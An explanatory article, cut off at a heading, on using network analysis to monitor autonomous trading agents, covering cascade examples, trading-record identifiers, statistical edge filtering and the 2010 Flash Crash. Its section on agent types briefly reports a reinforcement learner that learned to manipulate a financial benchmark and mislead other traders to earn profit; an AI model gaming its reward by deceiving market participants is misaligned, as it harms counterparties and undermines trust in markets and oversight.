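# Network analysis for monitoring autonomous trading agents and detecting vulnerabilities

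## Autonomous trading agents and the case for watching their interactions

An autonomous trading agent is a program that chooses and places trades in a financial market without a person approving each one. Banks, funds, specialist trading firms and private individuals use them to trade shares, currencies, futures and other contracts. Network analysis studies a system as a set of things and the relations between them. In a market, the relations might be who trades with whom, who holds the same assets or who depends on the same supplier. Researchers and supervisors use network analysis to look for systemic vulnerabilities, which are features of the whole market that let a local failure or shock cause wide losses.

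A few market terms recur in this subject. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, usually at a stated price or better. The order book is the exchange's list of unmatched orders, made up of bids to buy and offers to sell. Liquidity is how easily a trader can buy or sell a large amount quickly without moving the price much. Price impact is the price change a trade causes, as when a large sale uses up the best bids and continues at lower ones. Leverage is trading with borrowed money, which magnifies gains and losses and can force the trader to sell when the lender asks for more collateral.

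### Three kinds of agent

A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions that its programmers wrote, such as to sell 100 shares if the price falls 1% below the morning's level. Anyone with the code and the incoming data can predict its next order. An outsider without the code can often infer the rule from past trades, because the same situation produces the same order.

A reinforcement learner finds its rule by trial and error. Its designers specify a reward, typically profit, and training shifts the program towards actions that earned more of it. An observer can know the reward without knowing which strategy the program will learn. Shearer and colleagues (2023) trained a reinforcement learner to maximise profit in a simulated market, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading other participants about market conditions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent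 Risks from Advanced AI*, cite the experiment as a warning about agents in real markets.

If an agent stops learning before deployment, it responds to a given situation in a stable way, even though its decision rule is hard to read from its parameters. If it keeps learning after deployment, its past trades are less useful for predicting its future ones.

A language-model agent sends text to a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, and converts the answer into orders. *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, an opinion piece from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, describes one. Its author, a hydrologist in Calgary who had never traded, used an AI coding tool to build a platform that reads news feeds, Reddit and Twitter, estimates the probability of events and trades when the market price looks wrong. The platform sets the size of each position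 with the Kelly criterion, a formula that calculates the stake from the odds and the estimated chance of winning. It is therefore a language-model agent that also uses a fixed rule, so a single program can combine both kinds.

Language-model agents are the hardest to predict one order at a time. An observer would have to guess how the model will respond to a news item, and the same text can produce different answers on different runs. Knowing which model an agent uses does help predict its average behaviour. In an experiment summarised by Hammond and colleagues, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had populations of agents play a repeated game in which each gains by being selfish but all gain by cooperating. Agents on Claude cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time, while agents on Gemini frequently cooperated less than 60% of the time. The experiment used older models and a game rather than a market,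 but it suggests that it is worth recording which model each agent uses. It also hints at the danger of monoculture, in which many agents depend on the same or similar models, data or rules.

### Five sound agents in an unsound market

A network consists of nodes, here usually agents or accounts, and edges, which are recorded or inferred relations between two nodes. For example, suppose five invented agents, A, B, C, D and M, trade a single company's shares for a day. M is a market maker, a trader that offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between its two prices. An edge joins two agents that traded with each other, so this is a transaction network.

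During the day, A sells 200 shares to M and 30 to B, C sells 100 to M, and M sells 150 to B and 120 to D. In a diagram with a line between each pair that traded, M is in the middle, with a line to each of the others. A and B are also connected, so they form a triangle with M, while C and D are connected only to M.

Each edge has a direction, here from seller to buyer, and a weight, here the number of shares. A node's degree is its number of edges, which is four for M, two each for A and B, and one each for C and D. Centrality measures how important a node's position is, and it has several versions. Degree centrality divides the degree by the number of other nodes, which gives M a score of 1, A and B 0.5, and C and D 0.25. Betweenness centrality measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. If we ignore direction, A, B, C and D make six pairs, and every pair except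 A and B connects only through M. M therefore scores 5/6 and the others score zero.

Now give each agent a prudent rule for a day that starts with the price at 100.

- A follows trends and sells 100 shares if the price falls to 99.
- B uses leverage and sells 100 shares at 98, to keep its debt within the limit its lender set.
- C sells 100 shares at 97 and D sells 100 at 96, each to cap its losses.
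- M starts with no shares, buys from any seller until it holds 300, and then stops, since a market maker without a limit could go bankrupt.

Suppose also that every sale of 100 shares lowers the price by 1.

Bad news takes the price from 100 to 99. A sells, and the price drops to 98. That reaches B's limit, so B sells, and the price drops to 97. C sells and the price drops to 96. M now holds 300 shares and has stopped buying. D then tries to sell, but the order book has no buyers. The initial fall of 1 has grown to 4, and the next trade could take place at almost any price.

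None of the five agents malfunctioned. A tester who ran each seller alone with M, against the same news, would have passed them all. A would sell once and the price would settle at 98, while B, C and D would do nothing, because 99 is above their limits. The fault lies in how the limits were spaced and in four sellers relying on one buyer. If B's limit had been 95 instead of 98, the price would have stopped falling at 98. Real episodes are much more complicated. The best known is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

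The transaction network from the quiet day is useful for showing how much depends on M, but it doesn't show the chain from A to B to C to D, most of whom never trade with one another. To see the chain, an analyst needs a different kind of edge that joins two agents when a sale by one can push the price to the other's limit. Drawing that edge requires knowing the agents' holdings and rules, which traders normally keep private.

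### The proposal to monitor whole networks

Hammond and colleagues make the same case for advanced AI in general. An AI system that works as intended when evaluators examine it alone can still contribute to serious harm across a network. Size is also an unreliable guide to where the danger lies. They point out that the lines most likely to bring down a power grid are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded.

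They expect networks to change as AI agents take over roles from people. The networks may be larger, because software is easy to copy, and interactions may be faster. Connections may also be denser, because general-purpose agents can deal with more kinds of counterpart. The pattern of connections may change too. If AI agents prefer to deal with each other because it is cheaper or quicker, some could become more central than anyone intended. An update by one model developer might connect or disconnect a vast number of agents at once.

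They propose monitoring whole networks as well as the individual systems in them. They suggest tracking the amount of interaction among humans, among AI systems, and between the two. They also suggest looking for clusters of AI agents and measuring the centrality of AI nodes.

The quiet day in the five-agent market illustrates these quantities. Suppose A, B and M are AI agents and people place the orders of C and D. Of the 600 shares traded, 380 (63%) passed between AI agents and the other 220 between an AI agent and a person. A, B and M form a cluster in which every possible edge exists, and the most central node, M, is an AI agent. It is less clear what a supervisor should conclude from this. The 63% share means little without a baseline from calmer or more troubled markets, and a market with one dominant AI market maker may still be safer than a market with none.

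Hammond and colleagues include the proposal among their suggestions for future research. They give no formulas or alarm thresholds and report no trial on market data. They also recommend simulating such networks, though they note that a simulation must be realistic enough to predict anything yet simple enough to analyse. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published their report, invites funding applications on the same subject in *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*. The foundation asks, among other things, which network structures make groups of AI agents robust or fragile, and warns applicants that it will be hard to get results that are informative about advanced systems.

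All of these measurements require labeling each node as an AI agent or not. The available deployment figures show how hard those labels are to obtain.

### How far such agents are deployed in 2026

Conventional algorithmic trading is long established. According to CNA's commentary, it accounts for 70 to 80% of activity in spot foreign exchange, the market for immediate delivery of currencies. The commentary gives no source for this estimate, so the figure supports little more than the general point that programs do a large part of the trading there. It also does not measure how many of those programs learn or use language models.

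The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, has considered generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which pursues a goal through a series of its own actions. The *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), published on 1 April, reported little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI in core trading and investment. One main reason was that firms judged such systems too hard to interpret and predict for the gains to justify the risk.

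But the committee judged that risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly, as firms planned wider use. It was also concerned that a firm deciding whether to deploy an agent might not consider the harm to everyone else if markets became more prone to sharp movements. It asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, to do further work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets. Later in April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running simulations and scenario analysis focused on "herding", the tendency of traders to buy or sell together.

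The hydrologist in CNA's commentary objects that the committee looked in the wrong place, because it asked whether regulated firms had adopted agentic AI while people like him were building trading agents at home with no duty to report them. His point about coverage is fair, and later events have strengthened it. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) reported that on 27 May, two months after the committee met, the US retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to its platform to trade shares.

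The Information, a technology news site, reported that Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, about one for every 400 of the broker's 27.7 million customers. An agent can trade with the money in such an account without a person approving each transaction. Many customers were experimenting, however, and some seemed to use the agents mainly for research. finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) reports that by early October more than 150,000 customers had such accounts, and their agents were using Robinhood's tools nearly 30 million times a day. That figure may include price lookups, so it is not a count of trades. All these numbers come from Robinhood, and none of them gives the value of the agents' trades.

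The most striking claims concern prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. CNA's commentary cites a figure from the analytics platform LayerHub that AI agents operate more than 30% of the wallets, or trading accounts, on the prediction market Polymarket, but it does not explain how LayerHub distinguished AI agents from other programs. The South Korean outlet Digital Today printed the same figure in an article that also repeats performance claims by Valory, the company behind Polystrat. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* quotes a description of Polystrat as an autonomous AI agent that trades on Polymarket around the clock for its user. Language-model agents certainly trade on Polymarket, but very little evidence supports the 30% figure.

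Polymarket's trades settle on a public blockchain, so others can make their own counts. In *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), the data vendor Bitquery analyzed the 2.35 million wallets that traded between September 2025 and August 2026. It classed a wallet as machine-run if, in some month, it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Only 12,685 wallets met the test, about 0.5% of the total, whereas LayerHub's share would imply about 700,000. The wallets that met Bitquery's test made 63% of the trades and moved 28% of the money.

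Bitquery's test is deliberately strict and misses any program that pauses or trades slowly, as a language-model agent following election news might well do. Its results also depend on the definition used. The machines' share of the money rose to 44% when Bitquery timed completed trades instead of orders, and fell to 24% when it counted wallets only in the months in which they passed the test. Timing alone cannot distinguish a fixed-rule program from a language-model agent. Machine-run wallets accounted for 55% of the money in markets within 15 minutes of settling and 16% in markets more than a week from settling. This pattern fits fast, simple rules better than software that interprets news, but it does not prove which kind of program was trading.

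Other counts fall between the two extremes but don't settle the matter. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) found that 11% of nearly 12,000 active accounts had made 1,000 or more trades in six weeks. However, Pew sampled recent traders in ten busy markets, which overrepresents active accounts, and a determined person could trade that often by hand. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) labelled 760 of 12,355 wallets (6%) as bots, but it covered only wallets that bet on unlikely outcomes.

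Even a perfect count of automated wallets would not give the number of agents. One person may use several wallets and several people may share one, as *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out. The share of wallets that are automated is also a poor guide to their share of the market. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1% of Polymarket wallets, regardless of who or what ran them, accounted for 79.2% of financial participation.

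### From data to action

This kind of monitoring moves from data to a network, then to measurement, testing and action. An analyst first obtains data, such as orders, trades, holdings or the ownership of accounts. The analyst then decides what counts as a node or an edge, and that choice determines what the network can reveal, as the hidden chain from A to D showed. Next, the analyst calculates measures such as centrality or the share of trades between AI agents. The analyst tests whether these measures separate trouble from ordinary trading by comparing them with past crises, known cases of manipulation or what chance alone would produce. There is good reason to act only after this test. A supervisor might then question a firm, an exchange might halt trading, or a firm might use a kill switch, a control that stops an agent's orders at once.

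Errors in one step of this chain affect the later steps. If one supervisor labelled Polymarket's wallets by LayerHub's method and another used Bitquery's, their counts of AI agents would differ by a factor of more than fifty, and a better formula for centrality would not reconcile their results.

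## Turning orders and trades into a network

To build a trading network, an analyst chooses a set of records, decides which codes in them belong to the same participant, picks a time window, defines what counts as an edge, and removes edges that could have arisen by chance. Each choice can change the network, so two analysts may build different ones from the same records.

Jiang and Zhou (2010), in *Complex stock trading network among investors*, built a network from a Shenzhen Stock Exchange order log. The log covers one bank's shares in 2003 and contains about 3.9 million events from 595,836 investors, nearly all of them individuals. Each event has a time, a direction, a price, a quantity and an encrypted investor code. To find out who traded with whom, Jiang and Zhou rebuilt the order book using the exchange's matching rules. In their illustration, an investor sends an order to buy 500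 shares while five sellers are waiting at the best price. The exchange fills the earliest sell orders first. The first three sellers offer 200, 100 and 300 shares, so the buyer gets 200, 100 and 200 from them and nothing from the other two. The order therefore creates three edges, each running from a seller to the buyer and weighted by the number of shares traded.

They built one such network for each of 237 trading days. About a third of the orders never traded, so they added no edge to the network. The log has no field that distinguishes people from programs, so the networks are evidence about investors in general.

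### What the main records identify

For autonomous agents, it matters whether a code identifies a firm, an account, an algorithm or a model, because one firm may run many algorithms and many firms may build theirs on the same model.

Exchange order logs contain the most detail about trading behaviour, because they include orders that traders changed or cancelled. But each log covers only one exchange and contains only the identifying codes that the exchange releases. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's log, for example, gives researchers a code for the server that sent each order, but the code doesn't identify the firm or the algorithm.

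In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) tracks orders across exchanges. The exchanges told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that the CAT was fully in place in July 2024. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), it is US regulators' only source of order-level information across markets.

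In the CAT, each broker assigns a code to an account, and the CAT assigns each customer a single code that stays the same at every broker. An analyst can therefore treat one person's accounts at three brokers as one node. In January 2026, the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) ended the collection of customers' names, addresses and birth years, and required the CAT's operator to have those already stored deleted. A regulator who wants to know who is behind a code must now ask the broker. This slows an investigation but doesn't change the network's structure, because the codes remain.

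Neither code identifies an algorithm or a model. A fund that runs ten algorithms has one customer code. AI agents that trade through their own Robinhood accounts may have separate account codes, but the code alone doesn't distinguish an agent from a person trading by hand.

The future of the customer codes is uncertain. The exchanges told the SEC that they might later propose eliminating the database that links customer codes to accounts. Deloitte's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan Related to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reported another set of cost-saving changes in March. In April the SEC opened a review of the whole system, including how it generates customer codes, and asked for comments by 22 June. Cost is one reason for the review. The CAT's 2026 budget is about 156 million dollars, nearly three times the SEC's 2016 estimate of its annual cost. If the customer codes were removed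 and the account codes kept, a person with accounts at three brokers would appear as three nodes.

European Union transaction reports come closest to identifying an agent. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/590, an investment firm that reports a trade must identify itself, its client, the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and the person or algorithm responsible for executing the trade. The firm chooses an identifying code for each algorithm, which it must use consistently and never reuse for another algorithm. A supervisor can therefore draw a network in which each node is an algorithm.

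These fields still have gaps. Two firms that rent the same trading program will report it under different codes, and no field records which AI model an algorithm uses. If a private customer runs an agent at home, the firm leaves the decision field empty because the decision was made outside the firm. The reports also cover only completed trades. A separate regulation requires trading venues to keep records of orders, with the same two algorithm fields.

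Anyone can download the trades on a public blockchain, but the nodes in the resulting network are wallet addresses, which don't by themselves identify a firm, person or program. Analysts have to infer from behaviour which wallets are automated, as the competing counts of Polymarket bots showed. On some blockchain exchanges, traders deal with a pool of assets run by a program instead of with each other. The transaction network of such an exchange is a star with the pool at the centre, so it reveals little about how the traders are related.

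| Record | Firm | Account or customer | Algorithm | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo order log, as released to researchers | No | No, only a server code | No | No |
| Shenzhen order log, as released to researchers | No | Encrypted investor code | No | No |
| US Consolidated Audit Trail | Yes, the broker | Yes, by code and without names | Not from the customer or account code | Not from the customer or account code |
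| EU transaction reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the firm's own code | No |
| Public blockchain | No | Wallet address | No | No |

### Deciding who counts as one participant

In *Identifying dynamical network markers of financial market instability*, Ito, Hasada and colleagues (2026) looked for early warnings of market turmoil in Tokyo orders from November 2019 to December 2020. They had to infer the participants from server codes. Because one trader may use many servers, they grouped the servers in four steps.

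1. They looked for shared order IDs. An order keeps its ID when a trader changes or cancels it, so if one server places an order and another cancels it, both probably belong to the same trading desk.
2. They compared behaviour. For each server and day they listed 4,196 quantities: the volume of orders in each of 4,164 securities, and 32 other measures such as cancellations and completed trades. A clustering method then sorted servers with similar lists into 250 groups, a number that came from an earlier study.
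3. They reconciled the two results. The clustering had divided only 60 of 2,033 desks between groups. Ito and colleagues put those desks back together by hand, which left 198 clusters.
4. They sorted the desks into high-frequency traders, brokers, general investors and others. In 182 clusters every server came from the same type of desk, and each of these clusters became a participant. The servers in the other 16 clusters went into four catch-all participants, one for each type.

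This gave 186 participants: 68 high-frequency traders, 25 brokers, 3 general investors and 90 others. The types describe trading style. For example, to be classed as high-frequency, a desk had to complete no more than 25% of its orders and cancel at least 20% on many of the days studied. The types don't show whether a program followed fixed rules, had learned its strategy or used a language model.

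Ito and colleagues say they did not try to recover the exact set of servers behind each trader. This caution matters because grouping servers by behaviour can hide monoculture among AI agents. If two unrelated firms run the same strategy, the clustering may merge them into one participant, and a supervisor would then not see that two firms share a strategy. The similarity measure also depends on volume, so two servers that trade very little will look alike even if they trade different shares.

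An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and split one agent into two. In the five-agent market from the previous section, suppose the market maker M buys through one server, M1, and sells through another, M2, and the analyst doesn't know that both belong to M. A and C sold to M, so they now connect to M1. B and D bought from M, so they connect to M2. A also sold to B, which joins the two groups into a chain: C, M1, A, B, M2, D.

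M used to have a degree centrality of 1, and now each half has 0.4. A and B, which used to have a betweenness of zero, now have the highest scores, at 0.6 each. The market still depends on a single market maker, but the network no longer has an obvious hub, and a supervisor would watch the wrong agents.

If the analyst merges A and B, A's sale of 30 shares to B becomes a trade within one node and disappears from the network. This deletes a real trade if A and B are independent. But if they have the same owner, keeping them separate may disguise a wash trade, which is a trade between accounts under common control.

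Records that merge several owners can account for most of a market's trading volume. *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity* (Tumminello, Lillo and colleagues, 2011) examines trades in Nokia using Finland's official share register, which records them by owner. Foreign investors could register through a nominee, an intermediary whose single code covers several owners. Only 52 of the 164,130 codes belonged to nominees, but they accounted for about 90% of the volume. The register therefore gave much less detail about the owners behind most of the trading than it did about Finnish households.

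### Choosing the time window

An analyst must also decide how much time each network covers. In *Modelling and prediction of financial trading networks*, Betancourt, Rodríguez and Boyd (2017) used weekly networks to study natural gas futures (contracts to buy or sell gas at a later date) traded on the New York Mercantile Exchange from 2005 to 2008. Daily networks had too few traders and trades to show any groups, while monthly networks showed patterns similar to the weekly ones but in less detail.

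The weekly networks included only the 71 traders, out of 970, who were in the market for all four years, because the others' entry and exit dates were unknown. This made the networks easy to compare, but it excluded every trader who went bankrupt, and those traders are probably the most important ones for studying systemic vulnerability.

Co-trading networks, in which an edge means that two participants traded the same securities at the same time, are even more sensitive to the window. Suppose a news item prompts A to trade after 0.2 seconds, B after 0.9 and C after 1.1. One-second windows group A with B and leave out C, even though C traded closer in time to B than A did. One-minute windows group all three together, but also include everyone else who traded in that minute. With one-day windows, two programs that trade every day will overlap every day, whether or not they are related.

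The best time window depends on how quickly the agents react. One second is a long time for a high-frequency algorithm, while a language-model agent may need several seconds to read a news item and produce an order. In a market with both kinds, an analyst should probably build the network with several windows and check which edges appear in more than one.

### Trading with each other or trading alike

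Transaction networks usually weight each edge by the number of shares or contracts traded, but Betancourt and colleagues recorded only whether a sale took place in a given week. This simplifies the model, but it makes a sale of one contract look the same as a sale of 10,000.

Transaction edges are poor at finding agents that behave alike, because two agents that both sell in a panic are rarely each other's buyers. A co-trading network connects such agents. Ito and colleagues measured the overlap between participants i and j in each second as

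$$z_{ij} = \sum_{\sigma} y_{i\sigma}\, y_{j\sigma}$$

Here σ runs over the securities, which in the study were 547 heavily traded ones. The variable y is 1 if the participant traded that security during that second and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only when both participants traded the security, so the sum is the number of securities that both traded.

For example, suppose three agents are active in four securities during one second:

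| Security | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A and B overlap in W and X, so their z is 2. A and C overlap only in Y, so their z is 1, and B and C don't overlap. An agent's centrality is the sum of its overlaps, which is 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Ito and colleagues added these totals over 60 seconds to get one value per participant per minute, and used it as one of the inputs to their early-warning test.

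They calculated the overlap separately for buying and selling, and for new orders and completed trades. A co-trading edge can therefore join two agents that placed similar orders but never completed a trade. In another version, y is the volume traded instead of 0 or 1. If A trades 100 shares of W and B trades 300, W adds 100 × 300 = 30,000 to their overlap, so a few large orders can outweigh many small ones.

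### Separating real links from chance

In a busy market, almost every pair of participants will eventually trade the same security at the same time. An unfiltered co-trading network therefore has an edge between nearly every pair, so the analyst needs a way to remove unremarkable edges.

To map the Tokyo market, Ito and colleagues counted the securities that each pair had in common on each day and added up the counts over a month. They kept an edge if it carried an unusually large share of either participant's total weight. For a participant with k edges, the test is

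$$\left(1 - \frac{w}{s}\right)^{k-1} < 0.01$$

where w is the weight of the edge and s is the total weight of all the participant's edges. The left side is the probability that an edge would get at least that share if the total were divided at random. For a participant with ten edges, an edge with half the weight scores about 0.002 and stays, while one with a tenth of the weight scores about 0.39 and goes.

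This filter finds each participant's strongest relationships, but its threshold of 0.01 is not adjusted for the number of edges tested. The 186 participants form 17,205 pairs, and the filter tests each edge from both ends. If every pair had an edge and the weights were random, more than 300 edges would pass the filter by chance.

Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2010), in *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, proposed a test that allows for this. Suppose two agents are each active in 100 of 1,000 minutes. If their timing is unrelated, each of the second agent's active minutes has a 10% chance of being one of the first agent's, so they should share about 10. Suppose they actually share 40. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of sharing exactly X minutes by chance:

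$$P(X) = \frac{\binom{N_A}{X}\binom{T-N_A}{N_B-X}}{\binom{T}{N_B}}$$

T is the total number of minutes, and N_A and N_B are the numbers of minutes in which agents A and B were active. The top of the fraction counts the ways to choose B's minutes so that exactly X of them match A's, and the bottom counts all the ways to choose B's minutes. Adding up the probabilities for 40 or more shared minutes gives a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is the chance that two unrelated agents would overlap at least that much.

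The formula accounts for differences in how often agents trade. If two agents were each active in 600 of the 1,000 minutes, they would be expected to share 360 active minutes by chance.

The next step is to correct for the number of pairs tested. If each of the 186 participants were active in 100 minutes, independently of the others, the chance that a given pair shared 18 or more minutes would be about 0.7%. That is below an ordinary 1% threshold, so about 116 of the 17,205 pairs would get an edge by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.01/17,205, or about 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. A pair now needs at least 27 shared minutes to get an edge, and the pair with 40 still qualifies.

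The false discovery rate correction is less strict because it allows a small proportion of false edges among those it accepts. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets the threshold for each by multiplying the Bonferroni threshold by its rank. The hundredth p-value, for example, only has to be below 5.8 × 10⁻⁵. If at least 100 pairs shared 23 or more minutes, all those pairs would pass.

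The choice between the two corrections can greatly change the network. Tumminello and colleagues studied 11,385 Nokia investors who had traded on at least 20 days between 1998 and 2003. They classified each investor on each day as mainly buying, mainly selling or doing both about equally, and tested all nine combinations of these categories for every pair of investors. The Bonferroni correction left 36,664 links among 3,118 investors, while the false discovery rate correction left 330,404 links among 10,435.

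More than half of the links in the stricter network joined investors who bought on the same days and also sold on the same days. These investors were households, companies and institutions, and the register doesn't show which of them used trading programs. The method can therefore find groups that trade on the same days, but this result is not evidence about AI agents.

### The problem of busy minutes

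The hypergeometric test treats every minute as equally likely to attract trading, but activity in real markets varies over time. Ito and colleagues found that activity in Tokyo was higher near the start and end of each session and occasionally jumped after news.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 minutes are busy, and that each agent has 80 of its 100 active minutes among them. If the agents choose their minutes independently within the busy and quiet periods, they will share an average of 80 × 80/200 = 32 busy minutes and 20 × 20/800 = 0.5 quiet ones. This raises the expected overlap from 10 to 32.5. An overlap of 40 or more would happen by chance about 2% of the time, which is far too often to be significant after correcting for 17,205 pairs. The edge that looked certain was mostly the result of both agents trading when everyone else did.

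Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, derived a general formula for this error. When active minutes are sparse, the expected overlap is approximately

$$\frac{N_A N_B}{T}(1+\rho)$$

where ρ measures how uneven the minutes are. It is the variance of the number of active agents per minute, divided by the square of the average number. If every agent in the example behaved like these two, ρ would be 2.25, and the formula would turn the original 10 into 32.5.

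Catalano and Mantegna compared the hypergeometric test with a benchmark on data about genes, international trade and recipes. For the benchmark, they shuffled each dataset many times while keeping the totals on both sides fixed. In a market, this would mean preserving how many minutes each agent was active and how many agents were active in each minute. In the gene data, which were the most uneven, the hypergeometric test accepted 2,067 links and the benchmark only 882. In the trade data, the test accepted 1,532 and the benchmark 672. In the recipe data, where ρ was close to zero, the test added no false links when measured against the benchmark, but it missed 80 of 373. Catalano and Mantegna point out that the benchmark is itself a statistical assumption. Still, their results suggest that an analyst should calculate ρ before trusting the hypergeometric test.

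Tumminello and colleagues had a reasonable defence against this objection in the Nokia study. They checked that the number of investors buying or selling varied only moderately from day to day. The same shortcut would be harder to defend for intervals of minutes or seconds.

Shuffling market data in the same way would solve the problem, but it takes a lot of computing. An analyst would need at least 1.7 million shuffles to measure a probability as small as the Bonferroni threshold for 186 participants. It takes less computing to group the minutes by how many agents were active and test each group separately, much as Tumminello and colleagues did with genes that were equally common. This works only if each group contains enough data. The groups in their study of films and actors did not, so they used the simpler test and warned that some links would be false.

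These corrections can't show why two agents trade together. Two programs that both buy and sell car makers' shares whenever one of the companies reports earnings could pass every test, even if their owners have never heard of each other. An analyst needs information from outside the order and trade records to find out whether the programs copy each other, use the same model or just read the same announcements.

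## Reading the structure of a trading network: the 2010 Flash Crash and other futures markets

After building a trading network, an analyst summarises its structure in a few numbers. Many of the standard measures come from research on friendships, websites and other networks, so they need a new interpretation when an edge means that one trader sold to another. Futures markets are a good place to test these measures because US regulators hold records that identify the accounts on both sides of every trade.

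### What the measures mean when an edge is a trade

The five-agent market from the first section is small enough to work through by hand. On its quiet day, A sold 200 shares to M and 30 to B, C sold 100 to M, and M sold 150 to B and 120 to D. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if agent i sold to agent j and 0 otherwise. An agent's out-degree is the number of agents it sold to, and its in-degree is the number it bought from:

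$$k_i^{\text{out}} = \sum_j a_{ij}, \qquad k_i^{\text{in}} = \sum_j a_{ji}$$

M has an in-degree of 2 and an out-degree of 2, as one would expect of a market maker. A has an out-degree of 2 and an in-degree of 0, so it only sold. Degrees count trading partners rather than shares, so they don't show that M bought 300 shares, sold 270 and was left holding 30.

The betweenness scores in the earlier sections come from this formula:

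$$b_i = \frac{2}{(N-1)(N-2)} \sum_{s<t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(i)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

N is the number of agents, $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and $\sigma_{st}(i)$ is the number of those paths that pass through i. A high score suggests that an agent passes shares from sellers to buyers, but the network does not record the order of the trades. If M sold to D in the morning and bought from C in the afternoon, the network contains a path from C to D even though none of C's shares reached D.

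Eigenvector centrality gives an agent more credit for trading with well-connected partners. Each agent's score x is proportional to the sum of its partners' scores:

$$\lambda x_i = \sum_j a_{ij} x_j$$

Here an edge counts in both directions, and λ is the largest number for which the equations have a solution (2.34 in this market). If M's score is 1, A and B score 0.74 and C and D score 0.43. C and D score higher than the 0.25 they got on degree centrality because their only partner, M, has the highest score. This is less informative on an anonymous exchange than it would be in a friendship network, because the exchange matches orders by price and time. C didn't choose M and may never trade with it again.

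Reciprocity is the proportion of edges that have a matching edge in the opposite direction. It is zero on the quiet day. If B sold 10 shares back to M, there would be six edges and two of them would be reciprocated, so reciprocity would be one third. In a trading network, high reciprocity can mean that two dealers regularly offset each other's risks, or that the same contracts are going back and forth.

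The clustering coefficient measures how often an agent's partners also trade with each other:

$$C = \frac{3 \times \text{number of triangles}}{\text{number of connected triples}}$$

A connected triple is an agent together with two of its partners. M has four partners, so it is at the centre of six triples, and A and B are each at the centre of one more. The only triangle, formed by A, B and M, contains three of these eight triples, so C is 3/8.

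Assortativity is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge. It is positive if traders with many partners mostly deal with each other, and negative if they mostly deal with traders who have few, in which case the network is called disassortative. The quiet day's network has an assortativity of −0.81, because most edges join M to someone with fewer partners. In a related pattern, the core-periphery structure, members of the core all trade with each other, while members of the periphery trade only with the core. Here A, B and M fit the core, and C and D fit the periphery.

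The Shenzhen stock networks in the previous section have a similar shape on a far larger scale. Jiang and Zhou found that they were disassortative, with a few investors who had many partners and many who had only a few. There were barely more edges than investors, so clustering was very low. But more than 95% of investors were in a single connected group on every day they studied, so connectedness alone would be useless as a warning.

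### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash is the best-documented case of automated traders contributing to a market-wide fall. It centred on the E-mini S&P 500 future, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. The main US share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast.

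*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines the trading records in more depth than any other academic study, and it quotes the official report at length. According to the report, a mutual fund group started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. Mother Jones (2010) identified the seller as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. The program was a fixed-rule agent with a target of selling 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

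High-frequency traders, other intermediaries, long-term buyers and arbitrageurs bought the first contracts. The arbitrageurs simultaneously sold the underlying shares, or funds that tracked them, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the future fell about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

Then the high-frequency traders began to quickly buy and resell contracts among themselves, which the official report called a "hot-potato" effect. According to *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reproduces the report's summary, these traders traded about 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

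At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. By then the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

The disruption lasted longer in individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. MacKenzie (2015) describes Accenture shares dropping from about $40.50 to one cent and Sotheby's jumping from $34 to $99,999.99. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

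### Who held the contracts

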